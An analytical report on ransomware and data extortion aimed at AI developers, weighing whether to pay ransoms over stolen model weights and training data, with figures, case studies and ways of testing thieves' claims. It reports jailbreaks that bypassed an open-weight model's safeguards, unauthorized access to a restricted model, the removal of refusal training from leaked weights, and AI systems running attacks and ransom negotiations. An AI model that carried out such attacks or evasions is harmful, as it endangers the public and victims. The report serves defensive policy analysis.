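|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, April to June 2026 | Its own clients | 15% for theft without encryption | $150,000 |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Payments traced on blockchains | about 28% | $59,556 |
| FinCEN, 2024 | Payments that American financial firms reported | not measured | $155,257 |
| Sophos, 2026 | Organisations that answered a survey | 48% of those with encrypted data | $769,000 |

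All of these sources except Sophos include or emphasise small payments to some degree, and none covers AI developers separately. Coveware's 15% figure is the most relevant to the choice an AI developer would face over stolen files.

### Fewer payers and more attacks

The parts of the criminals' income fit together like this:

income = number of victims × share who pay × average payment

Based on Chainalysis' figures, there were 1.5 times as many claimed victims in 2025 as in 2024, but the share who paid was only 45% as large. That implies about a third fewer payments (1.5 × 0.45 ≈ 0.68). If attackers' total income stayed level, the average payment rose by nearly half. Total income is the most reliable of these figures, so the others are better guides to the direction of change than to its size.

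Attacks increased as victims refused to pay more often, but this doesn't show that refusing fails to deter attackers, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if victims had kept paying at the old rate. The average price of access to a victim's network also fell, from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to the security firm Darkweb IQ, whose figures Chainalysis published. Cheaper access would have increased attacks by itself, and refusals may have slowed the rise.

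Refusals may also have caused some of the attacks. According to Uren, the ransomware groups INC and Lynx are using AI to hack more often because fewer victims pay. Corsin Camichel, who founded the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that gangs now go after more small and medium-sized firms because they assume smaller victims pay faster. Coveware saw some support for this in 2025, when the group Akira attacked many mid-sized companies, asked for less and got paid more often than average. Refusals by large companies may therefore shift some of the harm to smaller ones.

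Camichel thinks attackers are working harder for diminishing returns, which should eventually drive some of them out of the business. Payment rates have fallen for three years, but no count of victims yet shows that effect.

None of these figures shows whether a refusal policy reduces attacks. Many victims who refuse make that decision after the attack, because they have backups or don't trust the thieves. Testing whether an announced policy protects a company would require comparing attacks on companies known to refuse with attacks on similar companies without such a policy. No such comparison appears to exist, and it would be hard to make because victims hide both attacks and payments.

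### North Carolina and Florida

In November 2021 North Carolina became the first American state to forbid its public bodies to pay ransoms, and Florida followed in 2022. Britain's planned ban would also cover private operators of critical infrastructure.

The North Carolina law covers state agencies and local governments, including schools and public universities. They may not pay or even communicate with an attacker who has encrypted their data and offered to decrypt it for a ransom, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments*. They must consult the state's technology department instead. Read literally, the law leaves out extortion without encryption, so a county could still pay thieves not to publish files they had copied but not encrypted.

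Under Florida law, a state agency, county or municipality hit by ransomware "may not pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand" (StateScoop, *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat*). The words "otherwise comply" seem to cover demands for something other than money, which an ordinary payment ban would miss. According to Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms*, officials may still talk to the attackers to learn what they took or to delay publication. The law also appears to exempt school districts and universities.

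The only count comes from North Carolina and covers just the first half of 2022, when ransomware hit ten public bodies: two cities, two counties, two school districts, three colleges and a state agency. None paid, according to Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban*. That is a real change in behaviour if public bodies elsewhere are a guide. In Sophos' 2026 survey, 72% of state and local governments whose data attackers had encrypted paid, more than in any other sector.

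It is much less clear whether the ban reduced attacks. State officials counted more public-sector attacks in 2022 than in 2021, but fewer than the 17 in 2020. The drop from 2020 is misleading, because the 2022 count was ten attacks in six months, a faster pace than 17 in a year. The rise from 2021 is weak evidence against the ban, because attacks were rising across the country. The law also required public bodies to report attacks to the state, so officials may have heard of incidents in 2022 that they would have missed before.

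The numbers are also too small to show an effect of the size that matters. If attacks arrive independently, a state that expects 17 a year will see the count vary by about four (the square root of 17) by chance. A 22% cut, the smallest that would make refusal worthwhile for the invented company, would lower the count to about 13, a drop no bigger than the ordinary variation. To distinguish such a cut from chance with reasonable confidence, officials would need about nine years of counts before the ban and nine after it, with nothing else changing.

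Critics gave reasons to expect the ban to have little effect. In the newspaper story that Government Technology republished, John Stark, a cybersecurity consultant who teaches at Duke University's law school, said that attackers aren't always aware of individual state laws and that some send malicious links to everyone. Galinkin, whose lottery model also treats ransomware as indiscriminate, worried that public bodies without good backups could lose data permanently. Ron Pierce, who runs an IT firm in the state, predicted that officials would break the law as soon as criminals disabled an emergency call centre. The state's chief information officer, Jim Weaver, expected the ban to deter attackers eventually but said it was too early to tell.

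In 2024, eight co-chairs of the Institute for Security and Technology's Ransomware Task Force also wrote that there had been no "clear decrease" in attacks on governments that had banned their own payments, though they gave no counts (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024, *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*). They said such bans could still be worthwhile because they keep tax money away from criminals and push public bodies to prepare.

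Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft who wanted a complete ban, told Cybersecurity Dive that this evidence was irrelevant. He said criminals in Russia may not know that a state has a ban, or even which state a victim is in, but would certainly hear of a national one. Jen Ellis, one of the co-chairs, partly agreed, saying that small standalone bans were unlikely to have a big impact, according to Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges*. If Callow is right, the results from the two states show only that bans don't deter criminals who haven't noticed them, which makes the effect of a national ban hard to judge in advance.

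A gang that can't distinguish North Carolina from neighbouring states is also unlikely to have checked what a mid-sized AI startup has said about ransoms.

### Evidence from kidnapping

Brandt, George and Sandler had far better data. They estimated that concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more terrorist kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. They sorted countries into three groups by how often each gave in to kidnappers, then estimated how much kidnapping rose after terrorists won concessions. Their statistical model of event counts allowed the normal rate of kidnapping to jump at certain dates, for instance when a new terrorist movement appeared.

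Over the longer period from 1978 to 2013, the effect was smaller, at 26% to 57%. Reversing an increase of that size would cut kidnappings by 21% to 36%. The low end is just short of the cut the invented company would need, and the high end is well above it.

The main difficulty with these estimates is that governments don't make concessions at random. Where kidnappers are numerous and well hidden, they will probably win more ransoms and also take more hostages, which can make it look as if the ransoms caused the extra kidnappings. Models that allow the rate of hostage-taking to jump remove some of this problem but not all. Governments also deny paying, so researchers don't see every concession.

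Brian Michael Jenkins reached a more sceptical conclusion in a 2018 review for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, titled *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* The United States has officially refused concessions since the early 1970s. Jenkins reviewed the historical record and earlier research and found little evidence that the policy had made Americans safer. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigners they can reach, and some want publicity or the release of prisoners more than money. Jenkins did not run a new statistical test, so his review leaves the policy's effect unproved but does not rule it out.

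The two findings are compatible. Ransoms may well fund more kidnapping in general, while one country's refusal to pay does little to protect its own citizens because kidnappers can't or won't choose victims by nationality. For companies, that would mean that payments harm everyone and a company that refuses alone gets only a small part of the benefit. This would support a general ban more strongly than it would support any one company's refusal policy.

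Italy came closest to a general ban. After more than 600 kidnappings since the late 1960s, a 1991 law let magistrates freeze the assets of a victim's family so that it couldn't pay. Kidnappings had almost disappeared by the end of the decade, as supporters of ransom bans often mention, but they had peaked at around 75 in 1977 and fallen a long way before the law passed. The police had got better at finding the gangs, and drug trafficking offered organised criminals more money for less risk. The law also gave some families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the authorities until they had paid.

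The Italian law also had an exception, which let a magistrate authorise a controlled payment to help the police trace the kidnappers. This had little downside for the state, because marked banknotes and a physical handover gave the police a real chance of an arrest. Investigators can follow a bitcoin payment too, but they can seldom arrest the recipient if he lives in a country that won't cooperate.

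Data theft differs from kidnapping in ways that mostly make refusal less effective. A kidnapper has to guard and feed a hostage and risks arrest the whole time, so a gang can hold only a few people at once, and each unpaid ransom is a serious loss. Data thieves can store the files of hundreds of companies for almost nothing. They can also sell the files if the victim refuses to pay, whereas few people would buy a hostage. Unlike many data thieves, kidnappers usually know whom they have taken.

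Refusing to pay is also less terrible when nobody's life is at stake, so a company's commitment to refuse should be easier to believe. This is probably the only way the kidnapping estimates understate how much a strict policy could help a company. Overall, they look more like an upper limit on the effect of refusing data extortion than a prediction of it.

### When attacks cost almost nothing

AI makes attacks cheaper, so gangs can break even when a smaller share of victims pay. If each payment is $150,000, Coveware's median, a gang that spends $15,000 on each attack needs one victim in ten to pay. At $4,200 per attack, Galinkin's estimate, it needs one in 36. If an attack cost only $439, the average price of access in early 2026, it would need one in 342.

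These figures are simplified. A gang that buys access still has to copy the files, negotiate and launder the money. Darkweb IQ says buyers still pay a premium for access that gives control of a large company's network. Access was never the main expense. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million to access brokers in 2025, under 2% of what ransomware gangs took in.

Even so, extortion would be less profitable if fewer victims paid. If a ban or a change in attitudes cut the share of payers from 15% to 5%, each attack would bring in $7,500 on average instead of $22,500, reducing the gangs' income by two thirds. But an attack costing $4,200 would still make a profit, and one costing $439 would bring in 17 times its cost. A ban that has exemptions, or that victims sometimes evade, would probably reduce the profit from cheap attacks without eliminating it.

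In 2026 AI made break-ins easier for some people, but several of them couldn't turn the break-ins into money. A single hacker used language models to get into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, and someone in Ethiopia breached at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Both struggled to get paid, according to Uren. In its first AI-run attack, JADEPUFFER told the victim to pay a Bitcoin address that Bitcoin's own documentation uses as an example, so the victim could hardly have paid even if they had wanted to. JADEPUFFER's email address didn't appear in any database of known criminals.

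In these cases the chance of payment was close to zero, so the attacks could not have made a profit whatever ransom they demanded. The operators lacked what established gangs have, such as working payment channels and a name that victims' advisers recognise. Uren concludes that sophisticated groups gain more from using AI to negotiate than from using it to hack.

By October, experienced gangs seemed to have more victims than they could handle. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported sharp rises in breaches that month, many between 30% and 100%. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli firm Sygnia, said it had turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. One was an American company that tried to pay a ransomware gang,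 which replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

The survey is limited evidence about AI or extortion. These firms sell help against hackers, they count different things, and not all of their incidents involved a ransom. Sophos and another security firm, Huntress, said their numbers were flat. Rapid7 reported 41% more incidents than a year before but no more severe ones. Recorded Future (2026) judged that AI had mostly added to established methods of attack in the first half of the year. Still, an acute shortage of responders across several countries suggests that something had changed.

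If negotiating time limits a gang's income, refusals affect it differently than in the break-even calculation. A gang with staff for 20 negotiations a month earns $450,000 if 15% of those victims pay $150,000 each. Even if AI brought it 200 new victims a month instead of 20, it would earn no more unless it could identify those more likely to pay. If the share who paid fell to 5%, its income would drop to $150,000, however little the break-ins cost. Widespread refusal would therefore still hurt it. One company's refusal would hardly matter to the gang, which would move on to the next victim, though a company known to refuse might never receive a demand.

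AI could remove this limit too. Chainalysis mentions ransomware groups that were testing AI negotiators in mid-2025. Uren reports that GuidePoint Security believes DragonForce uses language models to invent plausible pressure, including a claim to have its own lawyers. The Israeli company's attackers took bargaining advice from an AI agent. A gang that automated both negotiation and payment would be limited mainly by how many companies it could break into, and the break-even sum would then apply in full.

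The shortage of responders may push more victims to pay, because a company that can't find anyone to restore its systems has fewer alternatives. The American company that Sygnia turned away did pay, but that is a single case, and nobody knows what it would have done with help. If better incident response has helped lower payment rates, as Chainalysis believes, the shortage could raise them again.

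Refusing to pay is least likely to deter mass attacks that cost little to launch, and more likely to deter attacks on an AI developer's best-protected secrets. Copying the weights of a leading model would probably take skilled people a long time, so thieves who wanted only a ransom would start only if they saw a good chance of payment.

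## Threats to release dangerous model weights or training data

As of early December 2026, no criminals appear to have publicly been reported demanding money not to release a dangerous model, meaning one whose unrestricted release could help people cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The intruders at Fireworks AI took customers' unfinished models, but nobody has reported a ransom demand. Novo Nordisk refused a demand that covered AI models, but those were tools for drug research. A secret case is possible, since both the developer and its government would have good reasons to keep quiet.

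### How this threat would differ

Publishing stolen customer records mostly hurts the company and its customers. Releasing a model that can break into computers could hurt people who have never dealt with the developer, and the developer might count only its own losses when deciding whether to pay. Suppose a release would do $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $100 million. A payment that cut the chance of release by ten percentage points would save the developer $10 million on average and everyone else $990 million, so a selfish board would refuse to pay even $20 million. But if the developer also stood to lose $5 billion of business to competitors, the same payment would save it another $500 million. It could then pay to protect its business and say it was protecting the public.

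A developer cannot cancel a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen password. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that once weights are public, anyone can copy them and run them on private machines. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban users or withdraw it.

Most safeguards would stop working if a model's weights were stolen. A stolen copy comes without the filters on the developer's own service. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

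Governments might also want the model. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). The accusation is evidence that foreign companies want what the models can do, but extracting capabilities doesn't require a copy of the weights, so it doesn't show that any of them would buy a stolen copy.

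A thief can take a developer's ransom, promise to delete the weights and sell them the next day to a government, which could easily offer more than the developer would pay. The government would probably want to keep the model to itself, which makes a public release less likely. The developer could therefore pay, see no leak and never learn that a hostile government had its model.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos, April 2026

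In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a software flaw to break in. Anthropic gave access only to selected security teams, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research institute, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in building exploits.

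On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they managed this partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. The story came from one anonymous source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had used Mythos regularly since then, though not for hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating.

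These reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. Anthropic could close their accounts, so they would have little to extort it with, though they could keep anything the model had already written for them. The incident is better evidence about the risks of restricted releases, since every partner with access adds its own staff and contractors to the people who could reach the model.

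Copying the weights should be much harder. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* described 38 kinds of attack and proposed five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had strengthened the protections around its best model at the time, and that it expected them to stop criminal groups but not a state that specifically targeted the company. If that is right, these defences are most likely to keep out ordinary extortionists.

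### What a leak would add to open-weight models

The harm from a leak depends on what criminals could do without it. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, a leaked copy gives them almost nothing new. Several groups have therefore measured how far the best open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

AISI tested two open-weight models in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and they lack the active defenders of a real network.

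The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar to a closed model from February 2026 on hacking and to one from December 2025 overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

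| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025, hacking | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, general ability | Best available | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

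The lag also depends on which open-weight model is the best at the time. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported that it beat two leading American models at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits. Z.ai considered the model's hacking ability serious enough to hold back the weights for two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

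Whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview is disputed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. If Barry's gap of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 matches a model from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both could be right, since GLM-5.3 may be able to build complete exploits but less reliably than Mythos Preview.

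GLM-5.3 also has weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that testers set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An open-weight model as capable as a stolen one is therefore about as easy to misuse.

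In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), cybersecurity columnist Tom Uren concluded prematurely in June that open-weight progress had made the argument over withholding Mythos pointless. The best open-weight model at the time matched closed models from February, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. GLM-5.3 came about two months later. In the meantime, according to Fasano and colleagues, the security teams with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Criminals with a stolen copy in April could have been looking for the same flaws.

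A rough estimate of what a leak adds is therefore

added harm = extra harm per month × months until an open-weight model is as good

If a leaked model caused $2 billion of extra harm a month until open-weight models caught up five months later, the leak would add $10 billion of harm. With the measured lags of four to seven months, the total would be $8 billion to $14 billion. If thieves released the model three months into a five-month lag, the total would be $4 billion, because only two months would be left. The $2 billion figure is invented and is by far the most uncertain part of the estimate.

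The estimate may be too high for ordinary criminals, who would need expensive computers to run a leading model and might choose something cheaper. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it compared. Models that fit on consumer hardware take up to a year to match the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so a leak would at first mainly help organised groups with money.

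The estimate may be too low for other reasons. Competitors could study the stolen weights and release their own next models sooner. Law-abiding defenders can also use an open-weight model, as the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against intruders, but most would not use a stolen one. The lags for hacking are also weak evidence of the lags for biology, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests. If open-weight developers kept dangerous biology knowledge out of their models, a leaked model with that knowledge could remain uniquely dangerous for years.

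### One theft and a policy for all thefts

Take an invented developer whose stolen model would do $10 billion of harm to the public if released. The thieves want $50 million. They will release the model with a chance of 95% if the developer refuses and 85% if it pays. Both chances are high because there are other buyers and nobody can verify deletion. Counting everyone's losses:

refuse: 0.95 × $10 billion = $9.5 billion

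pay: (0.85 × $10 billion) + $50 million = $8.55 billion

The payment saves $950 million on average, or 19 times its cost, even though the thieves will most likely release the model anyway. Considering this theft alone, the developer should pay.

A policy of refusing to pay does less harm than a policy of paying if the ratio of thefts under refusal to thefts under payment is below $8.55 billion ÷ $9.5 billion, or 0.9. Refusal must therefore prevent more than 10% of the thefts that would lead to a demand. This threshold is lower than the 22% for the company with stolen customer records, even though paying saves almost 50 times as much here.

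Refusal needs to prevent only a few thefts to be the better policy, because payment does little to prevent release. The thieves release the model in 85% of cases after payment and 95% after refusal, so each payment avoids about a tenth of the loss, while each prevented theft avoids almost all of it. The ransom is tiny by comparison. Without it, refusal would need to prevent 10.5% of thefts to break even (1 − 85/95).

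| Assumption | Average saving from one payment | Fall in thefts that makes refusal the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| The invented developer | $950 million | More than 10% |
| Harm of $100 billion | $9.95 billion | More than 10.5% |
| Ransom of $500 million | $500 million | More than 5% |
| Payment cuts the chance of release to 20% | $7.45 billion | More than 78% |

Multiplying the harm by ten makes a single payment ten times more attractive but hardly changes which policy is better. That choice depends most on how reliably thieves keep their promises, which is also what developers know least about.

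A 10% fall in thefts is harder to achieve than it sounds, because refusing to pay can deter only thieves who need the ransom. If three in four thieves who would demand a ransom could also sell the model for enough to make the theft worthwhile, refusal would have to deter 40% of the rest to cut thefts by 10%. This calculation excludes states that steal a model for their own use, because they never ask for money.

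The release chances are guesses, and 95% after a refusal may be too high. Claims Journal (2026) reported that FulcrumSec told Reuters it preferred publishing Novo Nordisk's files to selling them, because publication would better discourage other companies from refusing to pay. But FulcrumSec also said it was holding back files about the machinery in the company's factories, because publishing them could endanger patients. A gang might be even more reluctant to release a dangerous model, if only because intelligence agencies would start looking for it. If the chance of release were 60% after a refusal and 55% after a payment, one payment would save $450 million, and refusal would be the better policy if it prevented more than 7.5% of thefts. If the thieves would never dare to publish, paying would not reduce the risk of release.

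### The case for paying to gain time

The calculation above treats a release as equally harmful whenever it happens, which understates the value of paying. Keeping a dangerous model secret matters mainly until open-weight models catch up, so the developer needs the thieves to hold off for only a few months, not to delete their copy or keep quiet forever.

Suppose the $10 billion is five months of extra harm at $2 billion a month, and that thieves who take the money and later break their word at least wait a while first. If they wait one month, a release does $8 billion of harm, and if they wait three months it does $4 billion. With the chance of release after payment still at 85%, the results are:

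| Delay before a paid thief releases the model | Average saving from one payment | Fall in thefts that makes refusal the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $950 million | More than 10% |
| One month | $2.65 billion | More than 28% |
| Three months | $6.05 billion | More than 64% |

A three-month delay therefore strengthens the argument far more than the ten-point drop in the chance of release does. Defenders could also use the time to make a later release less harmful. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to use it. The developer could warn governments about what the stolen model can do, and give defenders the same model so they can find the flaws that thieves would look for.

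Some evidence suggests that thieves wait after being paid, but all of it comes from ordinary data extortion. About a month after Change Healthcare paid BlackCat, another gang listed its data. PowerSchool also paid, and schools that used it received no demands until about five months after the theft. Neither payment was made in exchange for a delay, and nobody knows whether the thieves would have waited as long without the money.

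A government might find this argument more persuasive than a company would, because it is accountable for harm to the public and could use the delay to prepare wider defences, while a company can protect only its own products. An official who believes that a leak next week would shut down hospitals would consider $50 million cheap for even a month's delay.

### The case for refusing

Delaying a release would be worth much less if the thieves used the model themselves in the meantime. Stolen customer records have to reach fraudsters or the public before they hurt anyone, but a model that builds exploits is useful to a gang as soon as the gang can run it. Suppose the gang's own attacks did $1 billion of harm a month. A three-month delay would then avoid $3 billion of harm instead of $6 billion. The ransom would also help pay for the computers the gang needs to run the model.

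Warning defenders would not automatically protect the public either, because a fix helps only once it reaches users. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. If software developers rushed out thousands of fixes after a theft, they could reveal the flaws to attackers before most people had updated. An AI developer that paid the thieves for time but kept the theft secret, to save its reputation or because the thieves insisted, would waste that time.

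The thieves could also demand another payment every month. Five monthly payments of $50 million would total $250 million, still far less than the harm avoided, but the thieves can make the same calculation and raise their price. In Selten's kidnapping game, a kidnapper with a temper of 0.5 does best by asking for a third of what payment is worth to the victim. Here, payment reduces the expected harm by $1 billion even without any delay, so thieves who knew this would ask for about $333 million. A developer that agreed to $50 million in the first month should not expect the same price in the second.

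The payment could also show other criminals that there is a market for stolen models. So far, no one is publicly known to have collected a ransom for a dangerous one. In the example without delay, each extra theft causes $8.55 billion of harm if the developer pays again, nine times what one payment saves. Paying therefore does more harm than good if it causes more than one extra theft for every nine payments. Suppose five leading developers each face a 1% chance of such a theft every year, and news of a payment doubles this for three years. The payment would then cause 0.15 extra thefts on average, or about $1.3 billion of harm, which is more than it saved.

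This comparison also depends on the delay. If paid thieves reliably waited three months, the payment would save $6.05 billion and an extra theft would cost $3.45 billion, so paying would still be better unless it caused at least 1.8 extra thefts. Supporters of refusal therefore have to show that the delay is unreliable, or that the gang would do most of the harm itself. The second claim seems more plausible, at least for a model whose main danger is hacking.

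A refusal policy would be less credible against these threats than against any other kind, because a developer that has promised not to pay can save the public an average of $950 million by paying, and officials would probably be asking it to. A ban with national security exceptions, like the one the British government has considered, would have the same weakness.

### Stolen training data

The argument for paying an extortionist who threatens to release training data depends on how the release could harm people. Some training data consists of personal records, such as chatbot conversations or the recordings Mercor's contractors made. The people in these records have the same claim on the company as the students whose messages Instructure held, except that many of them may not know that a developer has their data.

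Novo Nordisk's stolen files included health and demographic data about its clinical trial participants. The company said the data did not appear to contain names or contact details, according to Paubox. FulcrumSec said it would not share the records of about 11,500 trial patients, which used codes instead of names. Codes offer limited protection against FulcrumSec, which once explained to a victim how to link the identities of the victim's customers across several databases.

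Most of what FulcrumSec took was commercially valuable instead. According to Information Age, the group claimed to have taken 33 trained models and 75 datasets, and first published three of the models as samples. It later released 30 models, which would complete the set, and about half a terabyte of microscope images of cells. Security Affairs' *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* lists a 16.7-gigabyte model that handles text, images and data on gene activity, 407 megabytes of biological and chemical training data, and the logs of 113 training runs. These are the group's claims. On 11 June, Novo Nordisk confirmed that someone had copied non-public data but did not mention AI models.

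FulcrumSec said Chinese buyers had shown "a good deal of interest", but that it decided to publish so that no single laboratory could "skip a decade of R&D for a few million dollars". A thief trying to sound principled might say this even without a serious offer. If the account is true, the group turned down money in order to publish, and a policy of refusing to pay would not have prevented that.

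Losing these trade secrets mainly hurts Novo Nordisk's shareholders. Other researchers may even benefit from the datasets, though companies would have less reason to produce such data if they expected to lose it. Novo Nordisk could therefore treat the $25 million demand over its models as a business decision. Paying it would not have ended the extortion, because another attacker was demanding $50 million over a separate, smaller theft. The company reportedly refused both demands.

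The same leak shows a danger in relying on thieves to be careful. FulcrumSec withheld the factory files because it understood what they could do, but it published the models even though it had admitted that it barely understood them. Nothing suggests that these models are dangerous, but the group could not have known that. A gang holding a model with dangerous biological knowledge might publish it, believing it was harmless.

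Finally, some data is hazardous in itself. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as texts useful for making biological weapons, before they train a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects a model whose weights are public. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data with risky biology filtered out. The filtered models had little of this knowledge, and their other abilities did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. Anthropic reported a smaller effect that summer: filtering reduced a model's above-chance score on a test of dangerous knowledge by about a third.

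Filtering the worst material out of training data makes stolen weights less useful for extortion. In the invented example, paying $50 million cuts the chance of release by ten percentage points, so for a single theft it makes sense only if a release would do more than $500 million of harm. If a developer had filtered its data, a release might do less harm than that, and the developer could refuse without much regret. Filtering would work better for biology than for hacking, because a model that can write and repair software needs much of the knowledge that helps people attack it.

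Filtering gives only partial protection, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A thief who took both the weights and the material the developer had removed could therefore do more with them together than with either alone. The removed texts may all be public already, but the developer has done the work of finding and sorting them. The developer has little use for this collection after training, and keeping it gives an extortionist something else to steal and threaten to release.

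Safety testing also produces hazardous data. Developers may have records of a model's answers from before they added safeguards, or answers that experts wrote to test it. Project Glasswing's partners had lists of software flaws, some presumably not yet fixed. Thieves with such a list could do immediate damage without running any model, but the list would become less useful as fixes reached users. The argument for paying to gain time is therefore stronger for a list of flaws than for the model that found them, provided the people who maintain the software know about the theft and can speed up the fixes.

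## What a developer can do besides paying

Most of a developer's other options are worth using even if it ends up paying. It should first find out what the thieves have, because some extortionists don't have what they claim.

### Testing the claim

The Gentlemen listed Nvidia without posting any files. According to Matthews, the group might have entered Nvidia's network, got data from another company or invented the theft. A developer can often narrow down these possibilities before replying to anyone. Posted samples may match an older leak or contain a supplier's name, and some carry a watermark, a hidden mark that differs from copy to copy. When a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that a customer's employee had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked.

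Network logs can help refute a claim to have stolen weights, because the files are large and take a long time to copy. Copying a one-terabyte model at five megabytes a second takes more than two days. In 2025 Anthropic said it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, which gives it more time to notice a theft. But slow copying works if nobody is monitoring the network. FulcrumSec took 1.3 terabytes from Novo Nordisk over more than two months, an average of about a quarter of a megabyte a second, which is roughly what a video call uses.

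If the logs don't show which files were taken, the developer can ask the thieves for proof. A list of file names is weak proof, since an intruder can copy the list without the files. The developer should pick, say, five files from the list at random and ask to see them. Thieves who hold a fifth of the files have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing all five. Thieves who hold 90% would pass 59% of the time, so passing suggests that they have many of the files, but not that they have all of them.

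Weights allow a neater test. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing the file in any way changes the fingerprint. Developers often store these fingerprints beside their files to detect corruption, so a thief could have copied the fingerprint alone. To rule this out, the developer sends a fresh random number and asks for

answer = hash(random number followed by the whole file)

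To check whether a thief has the model's weights, the developer can ask for a fingerprint of the file combined with a new random number, then compute the same fingerprint from its own copy. Only someone who can read the whole file can answer correctly, and the thief doesn't have to hand over any of it. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the thief is bluffing, because converting the weights to another format changes the fingerprint. If the answer is wrong, the developer can ask for the values at 50 random positions in the model and allow for rounding. A thief with half the weights would have about a one in a quadrillion chance of holding all 50.

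A live demonstration is weaker evidence that an extortionist has the model's weights. The people who got into Mythos in April could show the model working without having them. Even a few genuine weights may prove little. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's ordinary paid service, for less than $20. The developer should therefore ask about deeper layers.

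Asking for proof also shows the thieves that the developer is reading their messages and doesn't know what it lost. If it asks about one project, they learn which files it is worried about. Confirming that an answer is right is worse, because the thieves can show the confirmation to other buyers. A careful developer would include unimportant files in its request and never say whether the thieves' answers were right.

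### Playing for time

A company can talk to thieves without committing to anything, and use the time to prepare. Novo Nordisk seems to have gained about ten days by corresponding with FulcrumSec before it announced the breach. The hypothetical developer's stolen model would do $2 billion of harm a month until open-weight models caught up. If the thieves held off for ten days, that would avoid about $670 million of harm, more than 13 times the $50 million ransom. The gain would be about half as large if they spent the ten days using the model for their own attacks, which would do $1 billion of harm a month. A developer can therefore get some of the delay that a ransom might buy just by talking.

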